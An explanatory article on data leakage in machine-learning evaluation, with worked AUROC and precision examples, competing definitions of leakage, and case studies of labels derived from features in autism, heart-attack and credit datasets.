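# Data leakage and shortcut features in machine-learning evaluation

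## What a classifier's test score is meant to show

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into categories, such as emails into spam or not spam, or patients into likely or unlikely to develop a disease. In machine learning, an algorithm builds the model from past cases with known answers, and the developers then score it on other past cases that they kept back. Data leakage is a fault in this procedure that gives the model information about the answer that would not legitimately be available for the task. A worthless model can then get an excellent score. Leakage occurs wherever people make predictions from records, but much of the evidence comes from medicine, which produces many models. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a reporting guideline for medical prediction, cites at least 731 studies of covid-19 models from the first year of the pandemic.

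### Features, labels and held-out cases

A feature is an input variable that the model uses to make its prediction, such as a patient's age or blood pressure. The label is the quantity that the model learns to predict. Medical statisticians usually call features "predictors" and labels "outcomes". A label can concern the present (does this patient have pneumonia?) or the future (will this patient be back in hospital within 30 days?). During training, the algorithm has both the features and the labels and adjusts the model until its predictions fit the labels, but in real use only the features are available.

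A good fit to the training cases is poor evidence of how a model will do on others. *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models*, a set of course notes from the University of Edinburgh, illustrates this by comparing a linear regression with a "model" that predicts the same constant for everybody. The regression always fits the training data at least as well as the constant, even if the data are pure noise, because it can set its coefficients to zero and become the constant. Some other setting will almost always fit the noise slightly better. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), a tool for judging the quality of medical prediction studies, uses the term "apparent performance" for a score on the same data used to build the model.

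Developers therefore split their data. They train on one part, say 80%, and hold back the rest as a test set. The error they report is an average over the test cases:

test error = (1/M) × Σ L(y, f(x))

Here M is the number of test cases, f(x) is the model's prediction from the features x, y is the true label, and L is the penalty for predicting f(x) when the true label is y. If the test cases are drawn at random from the population on which the model will be used, this average is an unbiased estimate of the error over that whole population, just as a poll of randomly chosen voters gives a result that is right on average for the whole electorate. People therefore read a held-out score as a forecast of how the model will perform in use.

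*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives three conditions for inferring a classifier's performance on new cases from its test score. The test cases must be independent of the model, they must be drawn independently from the same distribution, and there must be enough of them. The last condition is the easiest to assess. If a model's true error rate on patients is 10%, a test set of 100 will typically show an error rate between 4% and 16%, and a test set of 10,000 will typically show one between 9.4% and 10.6%.

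A test set can easily lose its independence. Developers usually fit dozens of models with different settings, and if they choose among them by test score, part of the winner's lead is due to luck. The University of Edinburgh notes include the case of a competitor on Kaggle, a site that hosts prediction contests, who slipped gradually into fitting the public test set and reached second place on it. When the organisers re-ranked everyone on a second test set, he fell below one of the available baselines. The usual remedy is to compare models on a third portion of the data, the validation set, and use the test set only at the end. (In medical papers "validation" often means the final test itself, which causes confusion.) Even when developers only subtract the average from each feature, they should calculate that average from the training cases alone.

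### Cross-validation

When there are few cases, setting some aside for a separate test set leaves fewer for training. K-fold cross-validation uses every case for both training and testing. The developers divide the data at random into K parts, or folds, train a model on all but one of them, test it on the one left out, and repeat until they have tested on every fold. With 1,000 patients and ten folds, each of the ten models trains on 900 patients and makes predictions for the other 100. Every patient ends up with a prediction from a model that had not trained on them, and the average error over all 1,000 is the cross-validated estimate.

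Ten-fold cross-validation trains ten models, none of which is the one the developers will finally train on all the data, so it is not obvious what the score estimates. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved for ordinary linear regression that the procedure estimates the average error of models trained on other data sets from the same population, rather than the error of the model at hand. The same is true of a single train/test split. They also showed that the usual confidence intervals are too narrow, because each case is used for both training and testing, which makes the errors in different folds correlated. In one simulation, with 90 cases and 1,000 features, intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. Small differences between cross-validated scores on a small data set therefore deserve little weight. Cross-validation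 also doesn't reveal when a column of the data indirectly contains the answer, because the column does so in all ten folds.

### AUROC, worked out on 1,000 patients

Suppose a hospital has the records of 1,000 patients, of whom 100 developed a certain disease. The records contain two yes/no features.

| Feature | Present among the 100 cases | Present among the 900 others | All patients with the flag |
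|---|---|---|---|
| "Obese" | 40 | 270 | 310 |
| "Drug prescribed" | 80 | 45 | 125 |

Accuracy is a poor way to compare the obesity flag and the drug flag, since a model that labels everyone healthy is right about 900 patients in 1,000. The true-positive and false-positive rates are more useful. The true-positive rate is the share of cases that the model flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of other patients that it flags. These rates are 0.40 and 0.30 for the obesity flag, and 0.80 and 0.05 for the drug flag.

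Most classifiers produce a graded score, such as a risk between 0 and 1, and the user picks the threshold for acting on it. A lower threshold catches more cases but also raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold, and AUROC is the area under that curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case, with ties counting half. *CAGI, the Critical Assessment of Genome Interpretation, establishes progress and prospects* defines it the same way for contests in interpreting genetic variants. AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

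For a single yes/no feature one can simply count. The 100 cases and 900 others make 90,000 pairs. In 80 × 855 = 68,400 of these the case has the drug flag and the other patient lacks it, so the ranking is right. In 20 × 45 = 900 it is the wrong way round. The remaining 20,700 pairs are ties and count half, as 10,350. The sum, 78,750, divided by 90,000 is 0.875. Written with the two rates (TPR and FPR), the same count becomes

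AUROC = TPR × (1 − FPR) + ½ × [TPR × FPR + (1 − TPR) × (1 − FPR)] = (1 + TPR − FPR) / 2

For the obesity flag, the short formula gives an AUROC of (1 + 0.40 − 0.30)/2 = 0.55, hardly better than chance. *As easy as APC* (2021), a paper on time-series data, defines AUROC in general by this formula, but it is exact only for a score with two values. When a score has more values, the formula uses only one threshold and ignores the rest of the ROC curve.

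### Precision, recall and the area under their curve

A doctor who sees the flag on a patient's record wants to know how likely that patient is to be a case. Precision measures this as the share of flagged patients who are cases. It is 80/125 = 0.64 for the drug flag and 40/310, or about 0.13, for the obesity flag, compared with 0.10 among all patients. Recall is another name for the true-positive rate.

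Unlike AUROC, precision depends on how common the disease is. If the same 100 cases were among 9,900 other patients instead of 900, and the drug flag appeared at the same rates as before, it would appear on 495 healthy patients. Its precision would drop to 80/575, or 0.14, while its AUROC would still be 0.875.

As the threshold falls, recall rises and precision usually drops. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, and the area under it (AUPRC) is the average precision over all levels of recall. One can compute it by setting the threshold at each case's score in turn and averaging the resulting precisions. For the 80 cases with the drug flag, precision is 0.64. Catching the 20 without it requires flagging everybody, which lowers precision to 0.10. The average is 0.53, compared with 0.11 for the obesity flag. The chance level for AUPRC is the share of positive cases, as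 *Precision-Recall Curve (PRC) Classification Trees* (2020) notes, so an AUPRC cannot be interpreted without knowing that share. Giustini, Pitidis and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting documented prior intentional self-harm in emergency departments*, report an AUPRC of 0.380 and an AUROC of 0.800. Only 13.7% of their records were positive, so the AUPRC is nearly three times the chance level.

Statisticians disagree about whether to prefer AUROC or AUPRC when cases are rare. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argued that ROC plots can make a classifier look more reliable than it is. Many people have drawn from such arguments a general rule that AUPRC is better when cases are rare, which McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) dispute in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*. They point out that swapping a case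 with the non-case ranked just above it raises AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking (1/90,000 with the patients above), but raises AUPRC more near the top. On this view, the choice should depend on how the classifier will be used. A clinic that can call in only its 50 highest-risk patients has reason to care most about the top of the list, however rare the disease. The argument looks right. Precision-recall curves are also imprecise estimates when samples are small and cases are scarce, according to *Resolving power* (2023). The choice doesn't affect the comparison between the two flags, because the drug flag scores higher on both measures.

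### Decision trees and random forests

A learning algorithm would also pick the drug, as a decision tree shows. The algorithm starts with all the training patients in one group. It tries every feature (and, for a numerical feature, every cut-off) and keeps the split that leaves the two resulting groups least mixed in their labels. Splitting on the drug flag gives a group of 125 patients with 80 cases and a group of 875 with 20. Splitting on obesity gives 40 cases among 310 patients and 60 among 690, both close to the original rate of one in ten, so the algorithm splits on the drug first. It then repeats the search inside each group until all the patients in a group have the same label or the group is too small to divide. A new patient follows the splits down to a final group, and the share of cases in that group is the patient's score. Single trees are unstable, since changing a few training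 patients can change an early split and everything below it. A random forest grows hundreds of trees, each on a sample of the training patients drawn at random with replacement. It considers only a few randomly chosen features at each split, and averages the trees' predictions or takes their majority vote.

### Prediction time

All these scores estimate performance on new cases like the test cases, but the cases in real use can differ. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) cites the early Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial hospital warning system. Its developer reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but outside researchers measured 0.63 on 38,455 hospitalizations. Those were separate studies, so the gap may have several causes. Giustini and colleagues saw a similar drop within one project. Their model, which predicts whether an emergency patient's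 record contains a note of earlier self-harm, scored 0.800 on a random test split but 0.658 in a cross-validation that grouped the records by country.

New cases can also differ from test cases in how much anyone knows about them yet. Prediction time is the moment when the model would have to give its answer in real use. *Transparent reporting of a multivariable prediction model for individual prognosis or diagnosis*, the 2015 forerunner of the TRIPOD+AI guideline, calls it the "moment of prediction (T = 0)". Yang and colleagues call it "query time", and they want developers to distinguish between when a nurse takes a sample, when the laboratory produces the result and when a clinician can see it, since these may be hours apart. A research data set often hides these differences because it has one row per patient, containing whatever anyone had entered by the end.

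Some studies fix the time of prediction in advance. *Explainable Multimodal Machine Learning Predicts 90-Day Treatment Failure in Older Patients*, a study of pelvic fractures, sets it right after the first CT scan and initial assessment, at most 24 hours after admission and before the first definitive treatment decision. The model therefore excludes the treatment itself, the length of stay and the place of discharge. Giustini and colleagues built one version of their model on everything in the record, including the number of days in hospital, and another on what staff know at triage. The first version had an AUROC of 0.800 and the second 0.762. Only the lower score estimates how well the model would perform in a hospital that needs predictions at triage.

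The drug flag in the example has no date. Doctors may prescribe the drug for an earlier complaint that also raises the risk of the disease, in which case the flag is available at prediction time and 0.875 is a fair forecast. Or the drug may be the standard treatment for the disease, and 80 patients have the flag because a doctor had already diagnosed them. The flag would then be blank for all 80 at prediction time. The counts, the AUROC and the precision of 0.64 are the same in both cases, whether measured on a random test split or by cross-validation. Telling the cases apart requires knowing whether doctors prescribed the drug before or after the diagnosis.

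## What counts as data leakage

Whether the drug flag in the example of 1,000 patients is a leak depends on when doctors prescribed the drug. The standard definition of leakage is based on this kind of difference. Kaufman, Rosset and Perlich presented the definition at a conference in 2011 and, with Stitelman, extended it in *Leakage in data mining* (2012). They define leakage as the introduction of information about the target (the label) "that should not be legitimately available to mine from". "Data mining" was then a common name for finding patterns in large collections of records.

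### Legitimacy

Kaufman and colleagues call an input legitimate for a label if the people who will use the model can observe it when they want to infer that label. What they can observe differs between projects, so the same column can be legitimate in one and illegitimate in another. The label itself is never a legitimate input. Models that predict the future must also meet a "no-time-machine requirement", which rules out anything later than prediction time. An input can meet this requirement and still be illegitimate, since a blood sample taken before prediction time may give a result only afterwards.

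*When Can We Trust Early Warnings?* (2026), which predicts students' results from their activity in online courses, turns the time rule into a procedure. Its data come from several sources, such as a log of clicks and a log of assessments. For a cut-off time t, the procedure first reduces each source S to

S(≤t) = {r in S : τ(r) ≤ t}

where r is a single record and τ(r) is its time stamp. Only then does it join the sources or calculate totals. The order matters because a figure such as "logins this term" has no time stamp of its own. If someone has already added up the whole term, nobody can take out the logins after week four. The program also stores the latest time stamp among the records behind each group of features, and it halts if that time is later than t. In its strict setting it drops any field whose time stamps can't guarantee that the information was available, unless the developers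 state an explicit assumption that it was.

An entry with a correct time stamp can still leak later information if its value has been revised. In a discussion of the LessWrong forum post *three subtle examples of data leakage*, one participant considers the energy company Enron's revenue in 2000. If someone overwrites the original figure with a corrected one, the entry is still dated 2000 but contains a number that nobody had then. The participant advises leaving the wrong number in the historical data and storing the correction elsewhere.

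Many data sets lack dates. *Predictive Models on Random Data*, a Data Skeptic podcast interview with Claudia Perlich, who co-wrote the 2012 definition, includes an example from Amazon. Researchers there wanted to use customers' purchases in other categories to predict who would buy jewellery. In their model, people who had spent nothing in any other category were extremely likely to be jewellery buyers. Amazon had records only of people who had bought something, so anyone with no other purchases must have bought jewellery. The problem disappears if the task is to predict next month's jewellery purchases from everything bought up to today, but that requires dates, which a table with one total per customer and category doesn't contain.

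### Learn-predict separation

Kaufman and colleagues propose a two-stage remedy. During data collection, people tag every observation, usually with a time, so that the modeller can tell which labels the observation may help predict. The modeller then builds the data set from the tagged observations under two conditions, together called the "learn-predict separation". Each label gets only features that are legitimate for predicting it, and the training examples contain only information that is legitimate for predicting every label in the test set.

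The condition on features removes the drug flag from any patient whose prescription came after prediction time. The condition on training examples is easier to overlook. Suppose a hospital wants to test how a model would have worked on 1 January 2020, and the label is death within a year of admission. For a patient admitted in November 2019 and still alive on 1 January, nobody yet knew the label. The modeller has to leave that patient out of the training set, even though the database now contains the label and every feature dates from 2019.

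### Eight types of leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define leakage as a spurious relationship between features and label that arises from data collection, sampling or processing and is absent from the population the claim is about. They drew up a taxonomy of eight types, in three groups, from errors that earlier reviews had found in 294 papers. The list of affected papers had grown to 648 by May 2024, according to the project's Princeton University web page, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*.

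| Head | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No clean separation of training and test data | No test set | A model that copies the label of the most similar training case gets a perfect score on its own training data |
| | Pre-processing on both sets together | Developers copy rare cases to balance the data and split afterwards, so copies of one patient end up in both sets |
| | Feature selection on both sets together | Researchers keep the brain measurements that best match the label among all participants, including the test participants |
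| | Duplicates | Two merged image collections contain the same X-ray |
| Illegitimate features | (not subdivided) | A model predicts hypertension from the use of blood-pressure drugs |
| Test set not drawn from the population of interest | Temporal leakage | Developers train a model on records from 2020 and test it on records from 2015 |
| | Training and test cases not independent | Tissue images from one patient are in both sets |
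| | Sampling bias | A study of autism leaves out the borderline cases |

Selecting features before splitting the data causes leakage, because a feature may be chosen for matching the test labels by chance. In a dataset of 100 participants, half of them with a disease, and 10,000 yes/no features that are pure noise, each feature agrees with the label for about 50 participants, but the best will typically agree for nearly 70. If researchers pick that feature before splitting the data, it will appear to predict the label in the test set too, because the test participants' data were used to pick it. *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (Sasse, Nicolaisen-Sobesky and colleagues, 2023) cites a since-retracted paper that reported 91% accuracy in predicting suicidality in young people from brain scans and had selected its features in a leakage-prone way. *Don't Push the Button!* (Apicella,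 Isgrò and Prevete, 2024) reports that the scans had no predictive power once the selection was corrected.

Cases can be dependent even when they come from different people. Sasse and colleagues used brain scans from the Human Connectome Project, whose participants include twins and siblings, to predict scores on psychological tests. Siblings have similar brains and often similar scores, so a model can learn about someone in the test set from a brother or sister in the training set. Accuracy was lower when the researchers kept each family on one side of the split. Kapoor and Narayanan don't count such dependence as leakage if the claim is about a population with the same dependence. For example, a model for new members of families already in the data could fairly learn from their relatives.

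Split leakage occurs when test data influence training, regardless of what the features mean. It includes shared pre-processing, shared feature selection, duplicates and related cases. Splitting the data properly removes split leakage but not leaky features, which carry illegitimate information about the label in both the training and test sets. Some faults count as leakage even though they barely change the score. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), a study of 2,047 data sets, found that putting features on a common scale before splitting raised AUROC by less than 0.005.

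Kapoor and Narayanan don't divide illegitimate features into types, because deciding whether a feature is legitimate requires subject knowledge and varies from problem to problem. They ask researchers to fill in a 21-question "model info sheet", which includes an argument that each feature, or each set of similar features, is appropriate for the claim being made. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for science that uses machine learning, warns that having many features makes it more likely that at least one is illegitimate and harder to examine each one.

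### Features that are available but make the task trivial

Kapoor and Narayanan have two objections to predicting hypertension from blood-pressure drugs. A new patient would have no prescription yet, so the model would lack the information. If the prescription is already on record, the prediction is trivial, because a doctor can tell from the prescription that the patient probably has high blood pressure. The second objection applies even though a drug list on file at prediction time satisfies the no-time-machine requirement and the model may be just as accurate in use as in the test.

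Whether to call this leakage depends on what the developers claim. If they say that the model finds people with undiagnosed hypertension, the drug list is illegitimate, since those people are not yet treated for it. The test score comes largely from patients the model was never meant for. If a hospital wants to find records that are missing the diagnosis code, the drug list is a legitimate feature and probably one of the best available.

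Labels that follow from a formula raise a similar problem. One accepted criterion for diabetes is an HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar over recent months) of at least 6.5%. If researchers use that rule to create the label and also include HbA1c among the features, the model only has to rediscover the threshold. *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling* (2023) calls such inputs "defining features" and separates them from leaking ones, because it is legitimate to diagnose an illness by its agreed definition. It still treats them as a threat to validity, since they make other features redundant, even powerful ones. Sasse and colleagues call it leakage when developers construct the label from one or more of the features. The narrower usage fits the 2012 definition better, because a doctor may well have the HbA1c result at prediction time. In that case, the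 mistake is to present the threshold as a discovery. If the result came in after prediction time, HbA1c would be a leaky feature under any definition.

### Competitions in which the leak wins

Perlich was on the winning team in a Siemens Medical contest to identify breast cancer from medical images. As she told Data Skeptic, the team noticed by accident that adding the patient's identification number, supposedly random, improved the model's performance by about 30%. The numbers fell into four groups. About 30% of the patients in the lowest group had cancer and none in the highest did, compared with 6% overall. The organisers had pooled data from four places, and a patient's number indicated which one the patient came from. The places included a screening centre, where cancer was rare, and a treatment centre, where it was common.

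Using the number was legitimate for winning the contest. The organisers had supplied it, and Perlich thinks contestants may use anything in the data set. But it would be worthless for diagnosing a patient at a fifth hospital, so a score that depends on it is a poor forecast of clinical use. Perlich said she would have designed a different model for Siemens to use in practice. She also defended including the number, because doing so had proved that something was wrong with the data. Leaving it out wouldn't have fixed the problem entirely, since each centre's machine had its own grey levels and a model could still identify the location from the images.

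In a 2011 contest at the IJCNN conference, the organisers removed the names from a social network and asked contestants to predict its links. The winning team, which included Arvind Narayanan, later a co-author of the eight-type taxonomy, worked out which network it was and matched it to public data. Perlich considers this closer to cheating than to leakage because the contestants knew what they were doing. Leakage interests her because people build a useless model without noticing. The case is more clearly leakage under the 2012 definition, since looking up the links means using the labels themselves.

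In contests, an outside party keeps the test labels until the end. Most research lacks this protection because the scientist usually has the whole data set from the start, and Kapoor and Narayanan say this is often why leakage happens.

### Sampling bias and the breadth of the term

Borderline cases of autism are often the hardest to diagnose. Suppose 800 of 1,000 children clearly do or don't have autism, and a model is right about 95% of them but only 60% of the 200 borderline children. Its accuracy on all 1,000 is 88%. A study that leaves out the borderline children will report 95%, although a clinic can't leave them out. Kapoor and Narayanan count leaving them out as leakage. They acknowledge that earlier work did not treat sampling bias as leakage, but argue that it has the same cause as the other types (a spurious correlation between features and outcome) and the same effect (an inflated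 score).

Apicella and colleagues reject the view that sampling bias is a form of leakage. They argue that it distorts the evaluation, but that an evaluation can be biased without a leak. They also exclude trying many models on one test set, which they treat as the statistical problem of multiple comparisons, because no knowledge passes from the test data into training.

Earlier usage of "leakage" was looser than either side suggests. Elder (2016), in *It is a Mistake to Accept Leaks from the Future*, discusses studies of past share prices that cover only companies that still exist. Such a study can make a sector look like a great investment even though its shares crashed in 2000, because it leaves out the companies that failed. Perlich, too, told Data Skeptic that leakage is sometimes a form of sampling bias.

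The 2012 definition can settle some of these cases. An investor in 1999 didn't know which companies would survive, and a clinic doesn't know which children are borderline until someone has assessed them. Dropping the failed companies or the borderline children uses information about the outcome that is unavailable at prediction time, which is leakage even if it affects only the choice of test cases. Testing a model in one city and making claims about the whole country is different, because the choice of city doesn't have to use any information about the labels. Kapoor and Narayanan also count this kind of spatial bias as leakage, but the objection of Apicella and colleagues seems right here.

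Sasse and colleagues use "leakage" more broadly still, to cover any inappropriate use of data that makes a score too high or too low, or that produces a model nobody can deploy. In one of their examples, a developer centres the test data by subtracting each feature's test-set average. With a single new patient, the average is that patient's own value, so every feature becomes zero. Sasse and colleagues also count the repeated use of one public data set by many research groups, whose choices gradually adapt to it.

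Whether something counts as leakage also depends on the model's purpose. Apicella and colleagues point to transductive learning, which aims to label a fixed set of cases already at hand. An archive that wants to sort only its 50,000 scanned letters can use all of them, including the unlabelled ones, to set up its pre-processing. The same code would cause leakage if the archive were measuring how well the model will sort letters that arrive next year. Apicella and colleagues criticise an automated scan that reported leakage in about 30% of 100,000 publicly available programs, because it examined only the code and did not consider what each program was for.

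### Overfitting and distribution shift

A model overfits when it learns chance patterns in its training data that don't recur in other data. A clean test set exposes this because the score drops. Leakage raises the test score along with the training score. Perlich told Data Skeptic that leakage is not overfitting in the technical sense, since the held-out data has the same flaw as the rest. A decision tree with a single split on the drug flag is too simple to overfit much on 1,000 patients, but its score is worthless if the drug was prescribed after the diagnosis. The two faults overlap when there is no test set, which Kapoor and Narayanan list as leakage and also call a textbook example of overfitting.

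Distribution shift means that the cases in use differ from the cases in the test, for example because a hospital buys a new scanner or the model moves to a region with older patients. Both leakage and shift can make a model perform worse in use than its test score suggested. Testing the model on new patients from the same hospital, using the records as they stand at prediction time, helps distinguish them. If leakage inflated the original score, the model should score lower on this test even without a shift.

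| Fault | Score on the original test set | Score on new patients at the same hospital, at prediction time | Score at a different hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | Low | Low | Low |
| Leakage | High | Low | Low |
| Distribution shift | High | High | Low |

Sasse and colleagues describe a leaky feature as a kind of shift between the test data and the data a model receives in use. If x_end is a patient's record at the end of the stay and x_t is the same record at prediction time, the test measures the average of L(y, f(x_end)), while performance in use is the average of L(y, f(x_t)). They note the similarity to shortcut learning, in which a model relies on signals that are missing from the cases it is later used on. But with a leaky feature, the patients and the disease are the same in both averages, and only the record differs. Developers who have time stamps can restore the record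 to its earlier state, but repairing old data this way can't show how a new scanner will affect the images.

Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish leakage from distribution shift by what a model's developers claim. If developers test a pneumonia model at one hospital and claim only that it works there, the evaluation has no leakage, even if the model later fails at another hospital. If they claim that it works in hospitals generally, the same evaluation has leakage through sampling bias. Under the narrower definition of leakage, the broader claim is unsupported, but the evaluation has no leakage.

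Engineers can fill in the middle column of the table by running a model on a small scale before they rely on it. This is among the most common pieces of advice for detecting leakage, but Kapoor and Narayanan point out that it doesn't apply to research in which the score itself is the finding, such as a claim that civil wars are predictable. Researchers in that position have no product to try out, so they have to use the data and the way it was collected to argue that there is no leakage.

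## Features that encode the outcome

Researchers who can't try out a model in practice have to ask how each column of their data was produced. A feature can contain the label because the label was calculated from it, because it was recorded after the outcome and as a result of it, or because it is an administrative field that changes when the outcome occurs. In PROBAST+AI, a tool for judging medical prediction studies, Moons and colleagues address each case by asking reviewers to check that researchers determined the outcome without using the features, that they measured the features without knowing the outcome, and that the features would be available when the model is in use. Failures on these points don't count as data leakage in PROBAST+AI, whose glossary limits that term to development data that end up in the evaluation.

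A train/test split reveals none of these faults, because it divides the rows of a table and leaves the columns unchanged. *bioLeak* (2026), which presents a software package for finding leakage, demonstrates this with a deliberate leak. The split in its example correctly keeps all of a person's records on the same side. The example then adds a column with each person's average outcome, and the score rises. Since the split is unchanged, the whole increase comes from the new column.

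### Labels calculated from the features

*Label leakage unmasked* (Ben Ammar and Karamti, 2026) examines two public datasets that researchers use to train models to detect autism. One covers 1,054 toddlers, and the other covers 6,075 older children, adolescents and adults. Each record contains the answers to ten screening questions, a total score, a few facts such as age and sex, and a yes/no label for autistic traits. Earlier studies reported accuracies above 95% on these datasets.

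The label is not a doctor's diagnosis. It comes from the total score, as Ben Ammar and Karamti showed by counting:

| Group and score | Label "yes" | Label "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Toddlers, above 3 | 728 | 0 |
| Toddlers, 3 or below | 0 | 326 |
| Older group, 6 or above | 1,804 | 1,076 |
| Older group, below 6 | 0 | 3,195 |

For toddlers, the label is positive exactly when the score is above 3. In the older group, everyone labelled "yes" scored at least 6, but so did 1,076 people labelled "no".

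Ben Ammar and Karamti then trained models on three sets of features, using five-fold cross-validation. The results below are for gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Features | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Total score, ten answers, demographics | 1.000 | 1.000 |
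| Ten answers, demographics | 0.946 | 0.855 |
| Demographics only | 0.766 | 0.523 |

Ben Ammar and Karamti describe the rule for the older group as approximate, but the first row of results suggests that it is exact too. A model that used only the cut-off at 6 would have misclassified 1,076 people, but the actual models misclassified almost nobody, so something in the features must separate those 1,076 people from the rest. The simplest explanation is that the real cut-off is higher than 6. Without the total score, a model has to infer the rule from the ten answers, and none of the models did so completely.

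Cross-validation couldn't expose the problem because the same rule determined the labels in both the training and test folds. If the label is y = g(x) for every record, where g is the rule and x the answers, a model that learns g from the training records also predicts the test labels correctly. Testing the model in another country wouldn't help either if people there had used the same rule to label their data.

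As with HbA1c and diabetes, the features can be available at prediction time, and the mistake is in what researchers claim. Researchers who report detecting autism with 95% accuracy have measured how well a model reproduces a questionnaire's scoring rule. Removing the answers from the features doesn't fix this, because the label is still a questionnaire result. A better solution is to keep the answers and replace the label with a clinician's diagnosis, which the answers don't determine. Ben Ammar and Karamti cite recent work that did this and found that even a few of the toddler questions have some value for predicting a clinician's diagnosis.

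The AUROC of 0.766 is too high as a forecast for either toddlers or the older group, because it comes from merged data in which age reveals which dataset a record came from. The demographic features are age, age group, sex, jaundice at birth and family history of autism, and none of them enters the scoring rule. But 69% of the toddlers have a "yes" label, compared with 30% of the older group. A yes/no feature for being a toddler is true for 728 of the 2,532 positive records and 326 of the 4,597 negative ones, so on its own it has an AUROC of (1 + 0.288 − 0.071)/2, or about 0.61. Ben Ammar and Karamti noticed this effect and repeated the analysis within each dataset. AUROC was 0.615 for the toddlers and 0.733 for the older group. When they removed both age features from the merged data, AUROC fell to 0.536, close to chance. Scores in the Siemens contest were too high for a similar reason,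 since patient numbers revealed which hospital a patient came from.

Labels of this kind are common in medicine, where researchers often turn a depression questionnaire or a risk score into a yes/no outcome. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a review, found many studies that predicted kidney disease from the laboratory values that define it. Outside medicine, *AquaSense-ICS* (2026) describes a dataset for detecting attacks on water systems. Its first release based the label on thresholds for eight sensor columns, and a decision tree given only those columns reproduced the label with 99.5% accuracy. The other 20 inputs were altered copies of the eight, so removing every input connected with the rule left nothing to train on. The dataset's creators moved their benchmark to tasks with labels that don't come from the inputs.

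A rule that generates labels can be harder to spot when nobody has documented it. Liashkov, Varshavskiy and colleagues (2026), in *PaMIR*, assembled 19 public datasets for predicting borrower default. They rejected HMEQ, which other benchmarks had used, because a rule had generated its labels. Among other checks, they looked for any category with at least 30 borrowers, a default rate of at least 90%, and at least half of all defaults. Ordinary risk factors rarely separate borrowers so sharply.

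### Features recorded because of the outcome

A feature can also be a consequence of the outcome, even if nobody used it to define the label. People who have had a heart attack undergo examinations, receive further diagnoses and see doctors more often. If researchers collect this information after the heart attack, they can "predict" it from its consequences.

In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) measured how much features that encode the outcome add to accuracy. They used the 2022 Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System, a US telephone survey with 442,067 respondents. The label was whether respondents said they had ever been diagnosed with a heart attack, and 5.7% did. Dozens of earlier studies of this survey and datasets derived from it had reported AUROCs of about 0.89.

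Before fitting any model, Bin Tareaf and colleagues sorted 39 features into five tiers by risk of leakage. They then trained ten models on each tier, from logistic regression to large pre-trained models for tables, and repeated this with five random splits. The ranges below run from the worst of the ten models to the best.

| Tier | Features | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 39 | 0.8905–0.8933 | 0.412–0.429 |
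| Without coronary diagnosis and chest scan | 37 | 0.8395–0.8440 | 0.255–0.266 |
| Also without earlier stroke | 36 | 0.8309–0.8362 | 0.233–0.243 |
| The 37, limited to core questions in both 2022 and 2023 | 34 | 0.8385–0.8423 | 0.251–0.263 |
| Only what people can report without a clinician's input | 15 | 0.8178–0.8225 | 0.210–0.219 |

Two features accounted for most of the difference: an earlier diagnosis of angina (chest pain from a poor blood supply to the heart) or coronary heart disease, and a chest CT scan. Removing both lowered every model's AUROC by 0.049 to 0.051. The best and worst models on the full set of features were only 0.003 apart, so the choice of features affected AUROC far more than the choice of algorithm did.

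The loss of 0.05 came with a larger drop in AUPRC, from roughly 0.42 to 0.26. The chance level is 0.057, so the models went from about seven times chance to less than five times. Respondents with a known coronary diagnosis probably filled the top of the ranking, which counts for more in AUPRC.

Random splits couldn't reveal this problem, because respondents in both the training and test sets had answered after their heart attacks. A test on a later year would probably have missed it too. Bin Tareaf and colleagues applied their 2022 models to 430,755 respondents from 2023 without refitting them, and AUROC fell by less than 0.002. The models used the 34-feature tier, which excludes the coronary diagnosis and the scan. But the 2023 respondents also answered after their heart attacks, so a model that relied on those two features should have shown an equally small drop.

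Earlier work on the same survey series shows how this problem differs from split leakage. *Comment on Iacobescu et al. Evaluating Binary Classifiers for Cardiovascular Disease Prediction* (Eltawil, Byham-Gray and colleagues, 2026) examined a published accuracy of 99% on the 2021 data. The original researchers had created artificial cases to balance the dataset before splitting it, so some training records were near-copies of test records. When Eltawil and colleagues rebuilt the procedure, the same type of model reached 92%, and when they split the data first, it reached 77%. Part of that drop may have another cause, because balancing had also changed the share of cases in the test set. Splitting first removes artificial near-copies from the test set, but it would not remove a coronary diagnosis from the records that contain one.

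Sometimes the leak comes from the period the records cover, so no single column looks suspicious. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* gives the example of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers may use records only up to onset for patients with sepsis, but records from the whole hospital stay for other patients. Events that usually happen shortly before discharge, such as coming off a ventilator, then appear mostly among patients without sepsis. A model can learn to treat these events as signs of health, although a newly admitted patient won't have had any of them yet. Time since admission leaks the outcome in the same way. Using a comparable period for both groups would remove the difference.

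### Whether earlier heart disease is a leak

Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that leakage explains the high scores in earlier studies. All ten models lost the same amount of accuracy without the two features, which shows that the extra accuracy came from them. But the features could still be legitimate, because removing a genuine risk factor such as age would also lower all ten scores. Whether a coronary diagnosis is a legitimate feature depends on what the model is for.

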